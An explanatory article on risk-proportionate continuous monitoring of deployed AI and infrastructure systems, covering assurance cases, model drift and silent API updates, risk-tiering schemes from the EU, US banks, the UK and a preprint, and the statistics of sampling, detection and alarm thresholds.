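# Risk-Proportionate Continuous Monitoring of AI and Infrastructure Systems

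## What risk-proportionate monitoring is

Risk-proportionate continuous monitoring means supervising computer systems, and AI systems in particular, for as long as people use them. The organisation that runs a system measures how it behaves after launch, keeps records that other people can check, and controls each change to it. The more harm a system could cause, the more of this work the organisation does. A tool that searches a staff handbook may need little more than a usage log and an occasional review of its mistakes, while software that helps decide who receives a benefit needs frequent measurement and a quick way to switch it off. The approach draws on safety engineering, auditing and software operations, and borrows terms from all three.

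### Assurance and the configured system

Assurance means giving justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word to accountancy and describes the work as measuring something about a system, evaluating the result and communicating it to the people who have to rely on it. Engineers tend to be stricter. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) require good reasons to believe that a system will never do certain harmful things, or will do them no more often than a stated and very low rate, such as once in a million demands. They welcome recent work that has made AI more reliable, but argue that most of it does not amount to assurance because it puts no justified limit on how often the system fails.

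An assurance case is a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. *AssuranceOps*, an article from DNV, a company that classifies ships and certifies industrial equipment, compares it to a case in court. Its example is an autonomous ship with a vision model that spots obstacles. The main claim is that the ship can navigate safely when visibility drops. That claim rests on two narrower ones, that the vision model copes with fog and that the navigation system stays robust in the same conditions. Each of these needs its own support from tests, simulations or monitoring logs. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can find the step they want to dispute, which they couldn't do with only a list of good test scores, because the scores don't show whether the tests included any fog.

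An assessment of AI used in an office has to cover the whole system, not only the model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the term "configured system" for a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. A language model with excellent benchmark scores poses greater risks once it can move money, reads text written by strangers, and has its actions approved by reviewers who treat approval as a formality. The setting can also make an unreliable model safer. For example, a separate check on the server can reject every refund above a limit, whatever the model writes. Srivastava's wider framework is a proposal that nobody has yet tested in practice, but the definition is useful without it. One awkward consequence of the definition is that a test result can stop supporting a safety claim when someone changes the prompt or the tools, when the system is used in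 new conditions, or simply when the result gets too old.

### Why approval before launch is not enough

Conditions change after launch even when the software stays the same. DNV's ship meets glare and darkness, its cameras wear, it calls at ports full of unfamiliar objects, and its crew may come to rely on the automation in ways the designers never expected. This is called drift, a change in inputs, users or behaviour that makes earlier test results less reliable. Drift can be hard to detect because measuring a fall in accuracy requires correct answers to compare against, and in live use these often arrive late, cost money to collect or never arrive. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found this difficulty in both the research literature and practitioners' accounts.

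Suppliers also change their models. Many organisations rent a model and reach it through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which their software sends requests and receives answers. The supplier can replace the model while keeping the name that the software calls. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek has kept the name deepseek-chat in service since May 2024 while replacing the underlying model several times. A new safety filter, a rewritten set of standing instructions or a different rule for routing requests can also alter behaviour without any change to the model. The paper scored the public disclosures of nine model providers. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently points to, and none gave outsiders enough information to confirm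 that the model answering them was the one in the published safety evaluation. The scores measure disclosure, so a provider that changes its models very little could still score badly.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes in language models served through APIs. Before a model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and averaged each candidate's log probability over a batch of requests. A large enough gap between the averages of two batches suggests that something has changed. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of extra training. The team then queried 189 model endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four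 months and found 37 suspected changes. Some may have been harmless, because the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a small shift in probabilities may never affect a user. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Other changes have been large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Kirgis and colleagues held long conversations with ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed. Between March and June 2023, the share of GPT-4's code that was directly runnable fell from 52% to 10%. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses this drop to argue that customers should test a model update before adopting it, as they would any other software component. The 2023 measure counts only code that ran exactly as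 delivered, so a change in formatting could have lowered it as easily as worse programming.

Risk also depends on who uses a system and what they use it for. A drafting assistant that a council approved for internal notes can end up being used for letters to tenants, even if the model has no fault and the supplier has not updated it. One participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report said the stakes depend on whether the users are children, doctors or people in elder care, and operators often do not know. Others described staff who have an approved tool at work but still use a personal account to ask a different tool some questions.

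Finally, an AI system can answer the same question differently on the same day. This is partly by design, since a language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability. The probabilities also vary with the other requests in the batch and the processor that handles them, as Chauvin and colleagues explain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a comparison of 2023 models in which the same version changed its answer to a repeated question 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of how the system will handle its thousandth request, or of whether it has changed since launch. Anyone watching for drift needs to know how much the answers vary when the system hasn't changed.

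### Monitoring, auditing and release discipline

Suppose a town council runs a chatbot that tells residents when to put their bins out.

Monitoring checks whether the chatbot still works. Every morning a script sends it questions about fifty addresses and compares the answers with the official timetable. If more than one is wrong, an officer gets a message and switches the chatbot off. Continuous monitoring needs a stated frequency and a stated response, but the response is easy to forget. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what anyone planned to do about an anomaly. The detection delay is the time between the first wrong answer and the officer learning of it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends designing monitoring to keep that delay short, and also using reports from users to catch problems that automatic checks miss.

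A system's auditability is the degree to which an outsider can reconstruct what happened from its records. Suppose a resident receives a fine for leaving a bin out on the wrong day and blames the chatbot. To settle the dispute, somebody independent of the council has to establish what the chatbot told that resident, and which model and timetable it was using at the time. A dashboard showing 99% accuracy for the month doesn't contain that information, so the council needs a record of the individual answer.

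Release discipline is the process for deciding whether a change, such as a newer model from the supplier or the council's Christmas timetable, may go live. Somebody has to test the change, somebody has to approve it, and there has to be a way to undo it if it goes wrong.

The three depend on one another. If the supplier swaps the model without notice, the change bypasses the council's approval step, and only the morning script is likely to catch it. If an officer loads a timetable and keeps no record, no one can resolve the resident's complaint. Practitioners do not draw the boundaries consistently, and one question from the workshops was how monitoring differs from an audit.

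Continuous monitoring is usually not literally continuous. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* allows for monitoring in real time, at intervals or after particular events, depending on the risk and on how the system is built. Srivastava adds that people need not rerun every test all the time, but should review each piece of evidence when its period of validity ends or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first. Dynamic assurance applies this to the whole safety argument, so that the assurance case stays true during use.

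### The NIST report and its six categories

The most systematic attempt to map the field is Rao and colleagues' NIST AI 800-4, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026. It divides the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories, which the table applies to the bin chatbot.

| Category | Question | What the council might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do its dates match the timetable? |
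| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Does it reply promptly on a busy Monday? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? | Do residents understand the answers, and know that a machine wrote them? |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Can a prankster make it announce a false strike? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Does it handle residents' addresses lawfully? |
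| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do people without internet access lose their telephone line? |

Most software teams already monitor some of the first two. The last, impact, is the hardest to define, and participants asked how to do it. It is included because a system can do harm while working exactly as designed. The chatbot could give perfect answers and still leave some residents worse off if the council closed the telephone line to pay for it.

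Researchers from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal specialists, another had 26 outside experts, and the third, held with the NIST AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but these figures add up to 216. The researchers expanded their reading to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes.

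A study of this kind can show what practitioners find difficult, but not which monitoring methods work. Its main finding is that few people know which do, and that good practice, validated methods and common terms are all still immature. Participants were unsure what to measure. Each incident database applies its own criteria, and international standards and the European Union's AI Act define "AI system" differently. The workshops gave proportionally more attention to human factors than the papers did, which the study suggests may be a sign that researchers have neglected the subject. The study's review of papers stopped in June 2025, but the guidance remains unfinished. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin that uses SI for "super intelligence", listed monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

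### Why effort should follow risk

The proportionality principle holds that higher-risk systems should get more frequent, detailed and comprehensive monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* states it in nearly those terms. The UK government applies the same reasoning to assurance in general, so a low-risk use can rely on a smaller range of techniques.

The idea is older than AI. As machines took on more dangerous work, from steam engines to railways and then computer control, engineers came to demand more evidence of safety where failure would do more harm. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone is enough only for everyday risks; the most critical computer-controlled systems typically must fail less than once in a billion demands, which no practical amount of testing can establish. Industrial standards turned these differences in risk into grades, such as safety integrity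 levels, which limit how often a protective function may fail. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) also cites two security standards for industrial equipment, IEC 62443 and NIST SP 800-82, whose provisions for a system depend on its criticality and the consequences of failure.

One reason for the principle is that reviewers are scarce. Participants in the NIST workshops described trouble hiring qualified people and training existing staff, and according to the literature, many federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms. Human review is also expensive and may not keep pace with a fast system. If an authority divides ten reviewers equally among two hundred tools, the program that summarises meetings gets as much attention as the one that ranks benefit claims.

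The other reason is that excessive checking delays useful tools that could do little harm. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), reports that some departments make their controls too elaborate while others have too few, and that the most common failure is never deploying at all. It gives no counts, so this is best read as officials' experience. CDDO blames uncertainty about what is "good enough" more than the burden of the checks. If that is right, lighter requirements will not help much until somebody writes them down. Closer monitoring also reduces users' privacy, since people who inspect a chatbot's logs see more of what users told it in private.

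An organisation still has to decide what "risk" should mean when it allocates monitoring effort. Rao and colleagues list as an open question whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk at all or be specific to each use. DNV would concentrate effort where both uncertainty and potential impact are greatest, which differs slightly from considering potential harm alone. Under DNV's rule, a moderately harmful system that nobody understands well could deserve more monitoring than a more dangerous one with decades of operating records.

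## Sorting systems by the harm they could do

Before an organisation can match its checking to the risk, it has to give each system a consequence level, a class based on how much harm the system could do. Governments and banks use different methods but ask about many of the same facts.

### What goes into a consequence level

Severity covers more than injury and financial loss. Srivastava lists twelve kinds of consequence, including loss of privacy, discrimination and damage to a person's dignity, and does not assign a monetary value to the non-financial ones.

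Reversibility needs to be judged separately from severity, because a moderate harm can be permanent. If a customer-service agent shows one customer's account to another, the damage may be modest, but the disclosure can't be undone. Srivastava therefore counts any irreversible harm as high-consequence. The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for when the European Commission considers adding a use to the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission cannot treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*.

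The harm a system could do depends on how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The same EU criteria include whether people can opt out of the result, and whether age, poverty or lack of knowledge puts them at a disadvantage to the operator. A film recommender with ten thousand users, who can ignore its bad suggestions, can do less harm than a system whose approval a hundred people need to pay their rent.

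Authority to act means what the system can do without a person, whether that is drafting text, recommending an action or carrying it out. For agents, Srivastava grades each permitted action by how hard it is to undo, from actions with no outside effect to irreversible ones. An agent that can read a calendar and also delete a database should get the level assigned to deleting the database.

How quickly a failure causes harm matters relative to how long the failure takes to detect. A mistake in a benefits queue may do no damage until the next payment is due, while a bad instruction to a power grid could cut power to a city before anyone reads a report. Srivastava's test is whether the harm could begin before anyone detects the failure, and an answer of "unknown" counts as yes.

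Averaging these judgments would be a mistake, because a system that could kill one patient at a time might get a middling score for exposing so few people at once. The list omits the likelihood of failure because the organisation sorts its systems before it has tested any of them.

### Why a safeguard should not lower the level

A system's monitoring level should depend on its inherent risk, which is the harm it could do without its safeguards. The level determines how thoroughly people check those safeguards, so if adding a safeguard lowered the level, people would also do less of the checking that would show when the safeguard has broken.

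Srivastava gives an example with invented numbers. An agent fails in 4% of sessions, and 80% of those failures cause harm averaging 60 units of money, so the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.80 × 60, or 1.92 units a session. The operator then adds a limit check on the server, outside the model's control, and only 1% of failures now cause harm. The average harm rises to 70 because the failures that still get through are the larger ones. The expected loss falls to 0.028, though the agent fails as often as before. If a later update disabled the check, the expected loss would rise almost seventyfold, to about its old value, and an operator who had lowered the monitoring level would be watching less closely when it happened.

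Under Srivastava's scheme, good safeguards can lower a system's residual risk and, up to a point, allow lighter monitoring, but they don't change its consequence level. Deciding what counts as a safeguard takes some judgment. Taking the refund tool away from an agent lowers its inherent risk because it changes what the agent could do, whereas a cap on refunds is a safeguard because the cap can fail.

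### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Under the AI Act, a provider (the company that supplies a system) first checks that its product meets the legal definition of an AI system, then states its intended purpose. The system can then be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second applies to particular uses listed in Annex III under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment uses, for example, include filtering job applications but not booking interview rooms.

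A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. It must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasoning before launch and enter the system in an EU database. The third condition depends partly on proper human review, so the Act comes close to letting a safeguard lower a system's risk level.

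The duties attached to the class have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

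Under this method, the Commission weighs severity against the number of people exposed when it proposes changes to the list. The provider only has to check whether its own use is on the list.

### Materiality at US banks

US bank supervisors use a test that each bank applies for itself instead of a list. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April 2026, describes the test. The bank estimates a model's exposure, meaning how much its output matters to business decisions, for instance from the size of the loan portfolio it affects. It then considers the model's purpose. Models that help the bank meet regulations or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier. Exposure and purpose together determine materiality, and more material models get more rigorous oversight. For an immaterial model, the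 bank may need only to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

The guidance uses "inherent risk" differently, to mean the complexity of the model, its assumptions and the quality of its data. The bank considers these in light of materiality to judge the overall model risk.

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It covers statistical and quantitative models, including AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a traditional formula for predicting loan defaults but not to an agent that can move customers' money. The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI because they consider them new and fast-changing, and a bank has to rely on its own risk management for those systems.

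### The UK's four levels

CDDO's reference model, from May 2026, sorts public services by comparing them with four descriptions. Canada's government also has four impact levels.

| Level | What belongs there | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| R1, low | Uses with low consequences | Searching non-personal content, internal lookups, low-stakes summaries |
| R2, medium | Staff productivity and non-critical advice to users | Drafting assistants, meeting summaries that affect decisions |
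| R3, high | Eligibility, triage and sensitive advice | Benefits triage, ordering cases by priority |
| R4, critical | Legal or safety consequences, vulnerable groups, statutory functions | Decisions with legal or safety consequences |

The team also screens the service for nine categories of risk, including fairness, security and whether people can contest a result. It records the service's level and the name of an accountable senior official. Departments may subdivide the four levels but may not redefine them.

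### Srivastava's ordered rules

Srivastava's R-BED preprint, from November 2026, has the most explicit procedure. An assessor makes five judgments about each way the system could cause harm: the consequence class, from 1 (low) to 4 (severe); the exposure, from 1 (narrow) to 4 (broad); how well the safeguards have been shown to work; whether the evidence is current; and how good detection is. The assessor then reads six rules in order, and the first that fits sets the monitoring tier. T1 is the most intensive tier.

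| Rule | When it applies | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| TR1 | Class 3 or 4, with unmeasured safeguards, stale or unresolved evidence, or detection that may be slower than the harm | T1 |
| TR2 | Class 4 or irreversible, with verified safeguards, current evidence and fast detection | T2, never lower |
| TR3 | Class 3, with verified safeguards and current evidence | T2 |
| TR4 | Class 2 with broad exposure, and weak safeguards or evidence | T2 |
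| TR5 | Class 2; or class 1 with broad exposure and weak safeguards | T3 |
| TR6 | Anything else | T4 |

A class 4 system with untested safeguards starts in T1. It can move to T2 once an independent team has verified the safeguards, provided the evidence is current and detection is fast. It cannot move beyond T2, however good the safeguards are.

Read literally, the rules assign some systems too little monitoring. Srivastava distinguishes safeguards whose effect someone has measured from those that an independent party has also verified. TR1 applies when nobody has successfully measured the safeguards, while TR2 and TR3 require verification. A class 4 system with measured but unverified safeguards, current evidence and fast detection therefore matches none of the first five rules and drops to T4, which has the least monitoring. Weaker safeguards can also lead to less monitoring. If the potential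 harm is moderate but irreversible and few people are exposed, the system lands in T2 with excellent safeguards but in T3 with weak ones. Srivastava probably means "verified" more loosely and intends T2 as a minimum for anything irreversible. A few trial cases would have exposed both problems, but Srivastava describes the rules as untested, and no released software runs them.

### Five systems at the UK levels

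The UK method is the easiest to apply to an untested system because it needs no information about safeguards. In the table below, we assume that a public body runs each of the five systems.

| System | Severity and reversibility | People exposed | Authority | Speed of harm | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summariser | Low to moderate; staff can correct the minutes | Those the decisions affect | Writes text | Days | R2 |
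| Refund agent | Moderate; money is partly recoverable, leaked data is not | Every customer with an account | Starts payments, reads accounts | Seconds | R3 |
| Hospital sepsis alert | Severe; death is irreversible | Patients on the monitored wards | Warns staff | Hours | R4 |
| Power-grid operator's adviser | Severe; some effects are irreversible | Everyone on the network | Recommends actions | Seconds to minutes | R4 |
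| Benefits triage tool | High; late payment can't undo an eviction | All claimants | Orders the queue | Days to weeks | R3 |

The summariser is at R2 because people will act on its minutes. If staff used it only to remind themselves what was said, it would belong at R1.

The refund agent is harder to place because CDDO's examples are mostly of software that advises people, while this agent takes actions itself. Srivastava's preprint works through a fictional agent of this kind and classes an improper refund as a moderate, partly reversible harm. The irreversible harm in its example is disclosing one customer's account to another. That risk and the agent's power to move money support choosing R3, although a team that considered only small refunds could reasonably choose R2. The EU list has no entry for refunds, so the agent would probably not be high-risk there.

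The sepsis alert warns staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a nurse or doctor decides what to do. A missed warning can still delay treatment, and staff who trust the alert may look less carefully at a patient it has not flagged. CDDO puts decisions with safety consequences at R4, and human involvement is a safeguard that shouldn't lower the level.

The grid adviser belongs at R4 for the same reason. Its position under EU law is less certain, because AI in the electricity supply is on the list only if it is a safety component. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a narrow gateway. The July amendment excludes software used solely for performance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An adviser that only reduces energy losses might therefore be excluded, unless following its bad advice could cut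 power to a hospital.

CDDO names benefits triage as an example of R3. But many claimants are vulnerable and paying benefits is a statutory function, and both facts point to R4. R3 is defensible as long as the tool only decides whose claim a caseworker opens first. R4 would fit better if the tool started refusing claims, or if caseworkers stopped questioning the order it puts them in.

### Where sorting goes wrong

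All four methods leave most of the sorting to people with an interest in the result. In the UK model, the service owner is accountable for the level and also responsible for getting the service live, though lawyers and the data protection officer must be consulted. EU providers can declare their own listed systems exempt. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close some obvious loopholes. If a provider describes its system as suitable for almost anything, high-risk uses would count as part of its purpose, and excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes them. The law firm Freshfields notes that a provider could keep part of a larger system out of the high-risk class only if that part is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The guidelines are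 still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts. Srivastava proposes reporting which rule decided the tier, so that others can dispute it, and auditing some systems at random. It is still unclear whether assessors would agree with one another or could resist adjusting their ratings.

Sharp boundaries between risk levels make an answer that keeps a system at the lower level more valuable. CDDO's default minimum for accuracy is 85% at R2 and 92% at R3, and a service below its minimum must pause. A triage tool that is right 90% of the time can therefore operate at R2 but must pause at R3. R3 services also need approval from the department's assurance board, which some standard R2 services can skip. The EU's boundary is sharper still, since a listed use is either high-risk or not. Materiality at banks has no fixed steps, but this lets two banks treat the same model differently.

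A system may also need to move to a higher level when its use changes. If a manager begins using the meeting summariser to rate employees on what they say, the tool is now evaluating workers, which is one of the EU's listed areas. According to the European Commission, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the legal duties of a provider, but that only helps if somebody notices the change. SR 26-2 deals with the problem earlier by having banks watch immaterial models for signs that they are becoming material.

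Small harms can add up even when none of them alone justifies a higher level. If the summariser has a 1% chance of misreporting a decision at each meeting, the chance of at least one error in 100 meetings is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may well not be when one model writes the minutes for a whole department, because a single fault could affect hundreds of meetings in the same week. The Federal Reserve guidance recommends assessing risk across all of a bank's models as well as one at a time, because models can share data and assumptions. Srivastava's rules partly allow for scale by moving some low-consequence systems up a tier when they reach many people, but they do not add up harms from separate systems.

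### The case against fixed categories

Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Toward Adaptive Categories* that fixed categories are no longer enough on their own, partly because the same language model can summarise an article or support a clinical decision. This is less of a problem for the EU and UK methods, which sort uses and would give these two different levels. Their stronger argument is that systems can gain influence while their official purpose stays the same. For example, credit-scoring software that began as "decision support" came to make the decisions in practice as human reviewers increasingly deferred to it.

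They propose tracking each system along three dimensions: who makes the decision, how far the system runs without supervision, and who is responsible for the outcome. In their example, an emergency dispatch system starts by advising human dispatchers. As the city relies on it more, it acts in real time, and responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers. Closer oversight would begin when the system crossed a threshold, such as the point where people can no longer check every output and must check samples instead. Doctors similarly use body mass index, a continuous measure, with cut-offs at 25 for "overweight" and 30 for "obese".

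The main defence of fixed levels is that they are easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a tool ranks benefit claims, but would struggle to prove that it had moved too far along a scale of authority with no agreed unit. Fixed levels also let departments compare their systems and give suppliers some idea in advance of what they will have to do. Engin and Hand accept much of this. They acknowledge that their dimensions have no standard measure and that changing rules too quickly creates confusion, and they suggest keeping the EU's categories as a baseline.

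That leaves less to disagree about, since an organisation can keep its levels fixed and still measure when a system no longer fits its level. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals track how often clinicians override a diagnostic tool. A benefits office could do the same with its triage tool. If caseworkers changed the order of 30% of claims in the first month and only 2% a year later, the tool might have improved, or the caseworkers might have stopped checking. The office could find out by adding some wrongly ranked claims to the queue. If the caseworkers didn't correct them, the office would have good reason to move the tool from R3 to R4.

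## How much to check, and how often

A consequence level ranks a system against others, but a team still has to decide whether to read ten of the system's cases a week or a thousand. The right number depends on how much harm the checks can prevent and how rare the failures are.

### What monitoring can prevent

Expected loss is the chance that a system fails, times the chance that a failure causes harm, times the average severity of that harm. Monitoring mainly lowers the second of these, by stopping some failures before they cause harm.

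Srivastava splits that work into steps. Let d be the chance that the team detects a failure, t the chance that it then acts in time, and c the chance that timely action contains the failure. Each chance is conditional on the previous step succeeding, so all three steps succeed with probability d × t × c, and the fraction of the harm that remains is 1 − dtc. Suppose a team detects 90% of failures, acts in time on half of those, and contains 80% of those. It contains 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of all failures, and 64% of the harm remains. Perfect detection would lower that only to 60%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower it to about 35%, so this team would do better to pay for someone on call at night than for a better detector.

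Treating the share of failures stopped as the share of harm prevented requires several assumptions. Monitoring must not change how often the system fails or how severe the remaining harm is. Containment must come before the harm and prevent all of it. The team must estimate d, t and c for the same failures and conditions as the harm, and compare the result with no monitoring. The failures that get through must also be as harmful, on average, as failures were before. This last assumption is probably the easiest to break. If a detector mostly catches obvious mistakes that users would have ignored, more than 64% of the harm remains.

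The formula also describes an average. A single fault that affects thousands of cases at once can overwhelm the people who respond, and then a value of t based on ordinary days is much too high. The formula does not cover harm from a system that works as its designers intended.

Teams can estimate the three chances by running drills, but a few drills leave a lot of uncertainty. Ten successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100% for the success rate. Srivastava shows how such uncertainty adds up in an invented case with 100,000 sessions, where plausible ranges for every input mean that monitoring saves between 252 and 6,912 units of money. A team couldn't tell from these figures whether monitoring that cost 3,000 units would be worth buying.

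### How many clean cases are enough

If a team checks n cases and finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at confidence level C is 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n). For a true failure rate p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 1 − C.

At 95% confidence, 29 clean cases (cases without a failure) show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10, 299 show that it is below 1 in 100, and 2,995 show that it is below 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives roughly the same limits. If one case fails, the team needs 473 cases to support the 1-in-100 limit. Srivastava asks teams to choose the limit before they start so that they can't pick one to fit their results. In the fictional refund example, 25 clean attempts were too few for a limit of 1 in 10, but a retest with 60 was enough.

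The arithmetic assumes independent cases that represent real use. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers have to pick cases at random, in the proportions in which they occur in use, and need a reliable way of telling right answers from wrong ones. They also need grounds to think that the future will resemble the past. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one case than to three hundred. A new model from the supplier also resets the count, at least in part. A team that checks ten cases a day and receives a new model every month can only just reach the 1-in-100 limit before it has to start again.

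### Why observation cannot establish very low failure rates

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower requires about ten times as many failure-free cases, and for the most dangerous systems the number required is impractically large. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and watches it run for some number of hours without failing. The observer should then give even odds that it will run for the same number of hours again without failing, so even odds on a billion hours require watching a billion hours first. Prior confidence helps only if it is already very strong. Someone who can test for 1,000 hours and wants even odds on a million must more or less believe from the start that the program will run for a million hours without failing.

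Finding and fixing bugs doesn't close the gap either. In test data from a command-and-control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The common faults had appeared first, and each remaining fault rarely caused a failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test a system that may fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 contains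 a similar warning about testing for ultra-high reliability.

Having three teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote does not remove the need to wait for rare failures. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But to establish that independence, testers would have to watch for joint failures, which are as rare as the failures they were trying to avoid waiting for. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

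The same caution applies to adding a second AI checker. If one checker misses 10% of failures and the other misses 20%, the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. If both are built on the same language model, that share is probably closer to 10% than to the 2% expected if their misses were independent.

Slow systems are an exception. A program that receives one input a month but can be tested in a tenth of a second per input would need only 16 days of testing by Butler and Finelli's calculation, although someone would still have to know the correct output for every test.

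Bloomfield and Rushby describe how aircraft engineers can forecast longer operation without failure than testing alone would justify. If careful study of the design makes engineers 95% confident that it contains no relevant faults, each hour without failure supports a forecast of about ten more. Testing for 10,000 hours can therefore justify a forecast for the first 100,000 hours of service, and that service supports a forecast for the next, longer period. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this depth of understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, so they would look for it in simpler components that guard the AI.

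A dashboard that shows no problems doesn't prove that a grid operator's AI adviser will never help cause a blackout. The operator can still measure more frequent events, such as near misses, and deliberately trigger the guards to see whether they work. This is worth doing because, in a statistical model by Bishop that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

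### A sample and a detector compared

Most office software fails often enough for people to measure the rate, and the hard part is noticing when that rate changes. Suppose an agency's system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and harmful errors rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. The system then makes 50 harmful errors a day instead of 10, so each day of delay results in 40 extra harmful errors.

The agency could read a random sample of 100 decisions a day. Or it could run an automatic detector that flags 80% of harmful errors and 1% of correct decisions, and have staff read every flagged decision.

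| Each day, on average | Sample, before the rise | Sample, after | Detector, before the rise | Detector, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases to read | 100 | 100 | 108 | 140 |
| Harmful errors among them | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8 | 40 |
| Chance of at least one | 10% | 39% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Harmful errors missed | 9.9 | 49.5 | 2 | 10 |

With the detector, staff find 80 times as many errors for a similar amount of reading. They would also notice the rise within a day, because the number of errors they confirm would jump from about 8 to about 40. But 93% of the flags on a normal day are false, and staff who keep finding nothing may start to skim.

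With the random sample, the first error after the rise appears after two and a half days on average, by which time there have been about 100 extra harmful errors. One error is weak evidence of a rise, because the sample also contains one on about a tenth of normal days. If the agency raised the alarm every time, it would have a false alarm every ten or eleven days. Waiting for two errors on the same day would cut false alarms to about one in 215 days, but the average delay would then be 11 days, with about 445 extra harmful errors in that time.

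The 80% figure that makes the detector look best applies only to the kinds of error its makers tested it on. If the benefit rules change and nobody updates the decision software or the detector, all 40 new errors could pass without a flag. The alerts would stay at about 108 a day, and only the random sample would give staff a chance of discovering the problem.

### When to raise the alarm

In a sequential test, staff update a running score after every case they check. An error on Monday and another on Tuesday are together more suspicious than either alone, and restarting the count each morning would lose that information.

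The oldest of these methods is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in 1945. It compares two possible error rates, here 1 and 5 in 1,000. The score starts at 1. A harmful error is five times as likely at the higher rate, so each one multiplies the score by 5. A correct decision is slightly less likely at the higher rate and multiplies the score by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. Roughly 400 correct decisions cancel one error. The tester stops when the score passes an upper limit, which favours the higher rate, or a lower limit, which favours the lower one. With an upper limit of 20, three errors in about 460 cases would be enough to stop the test in favour of the higher rate.

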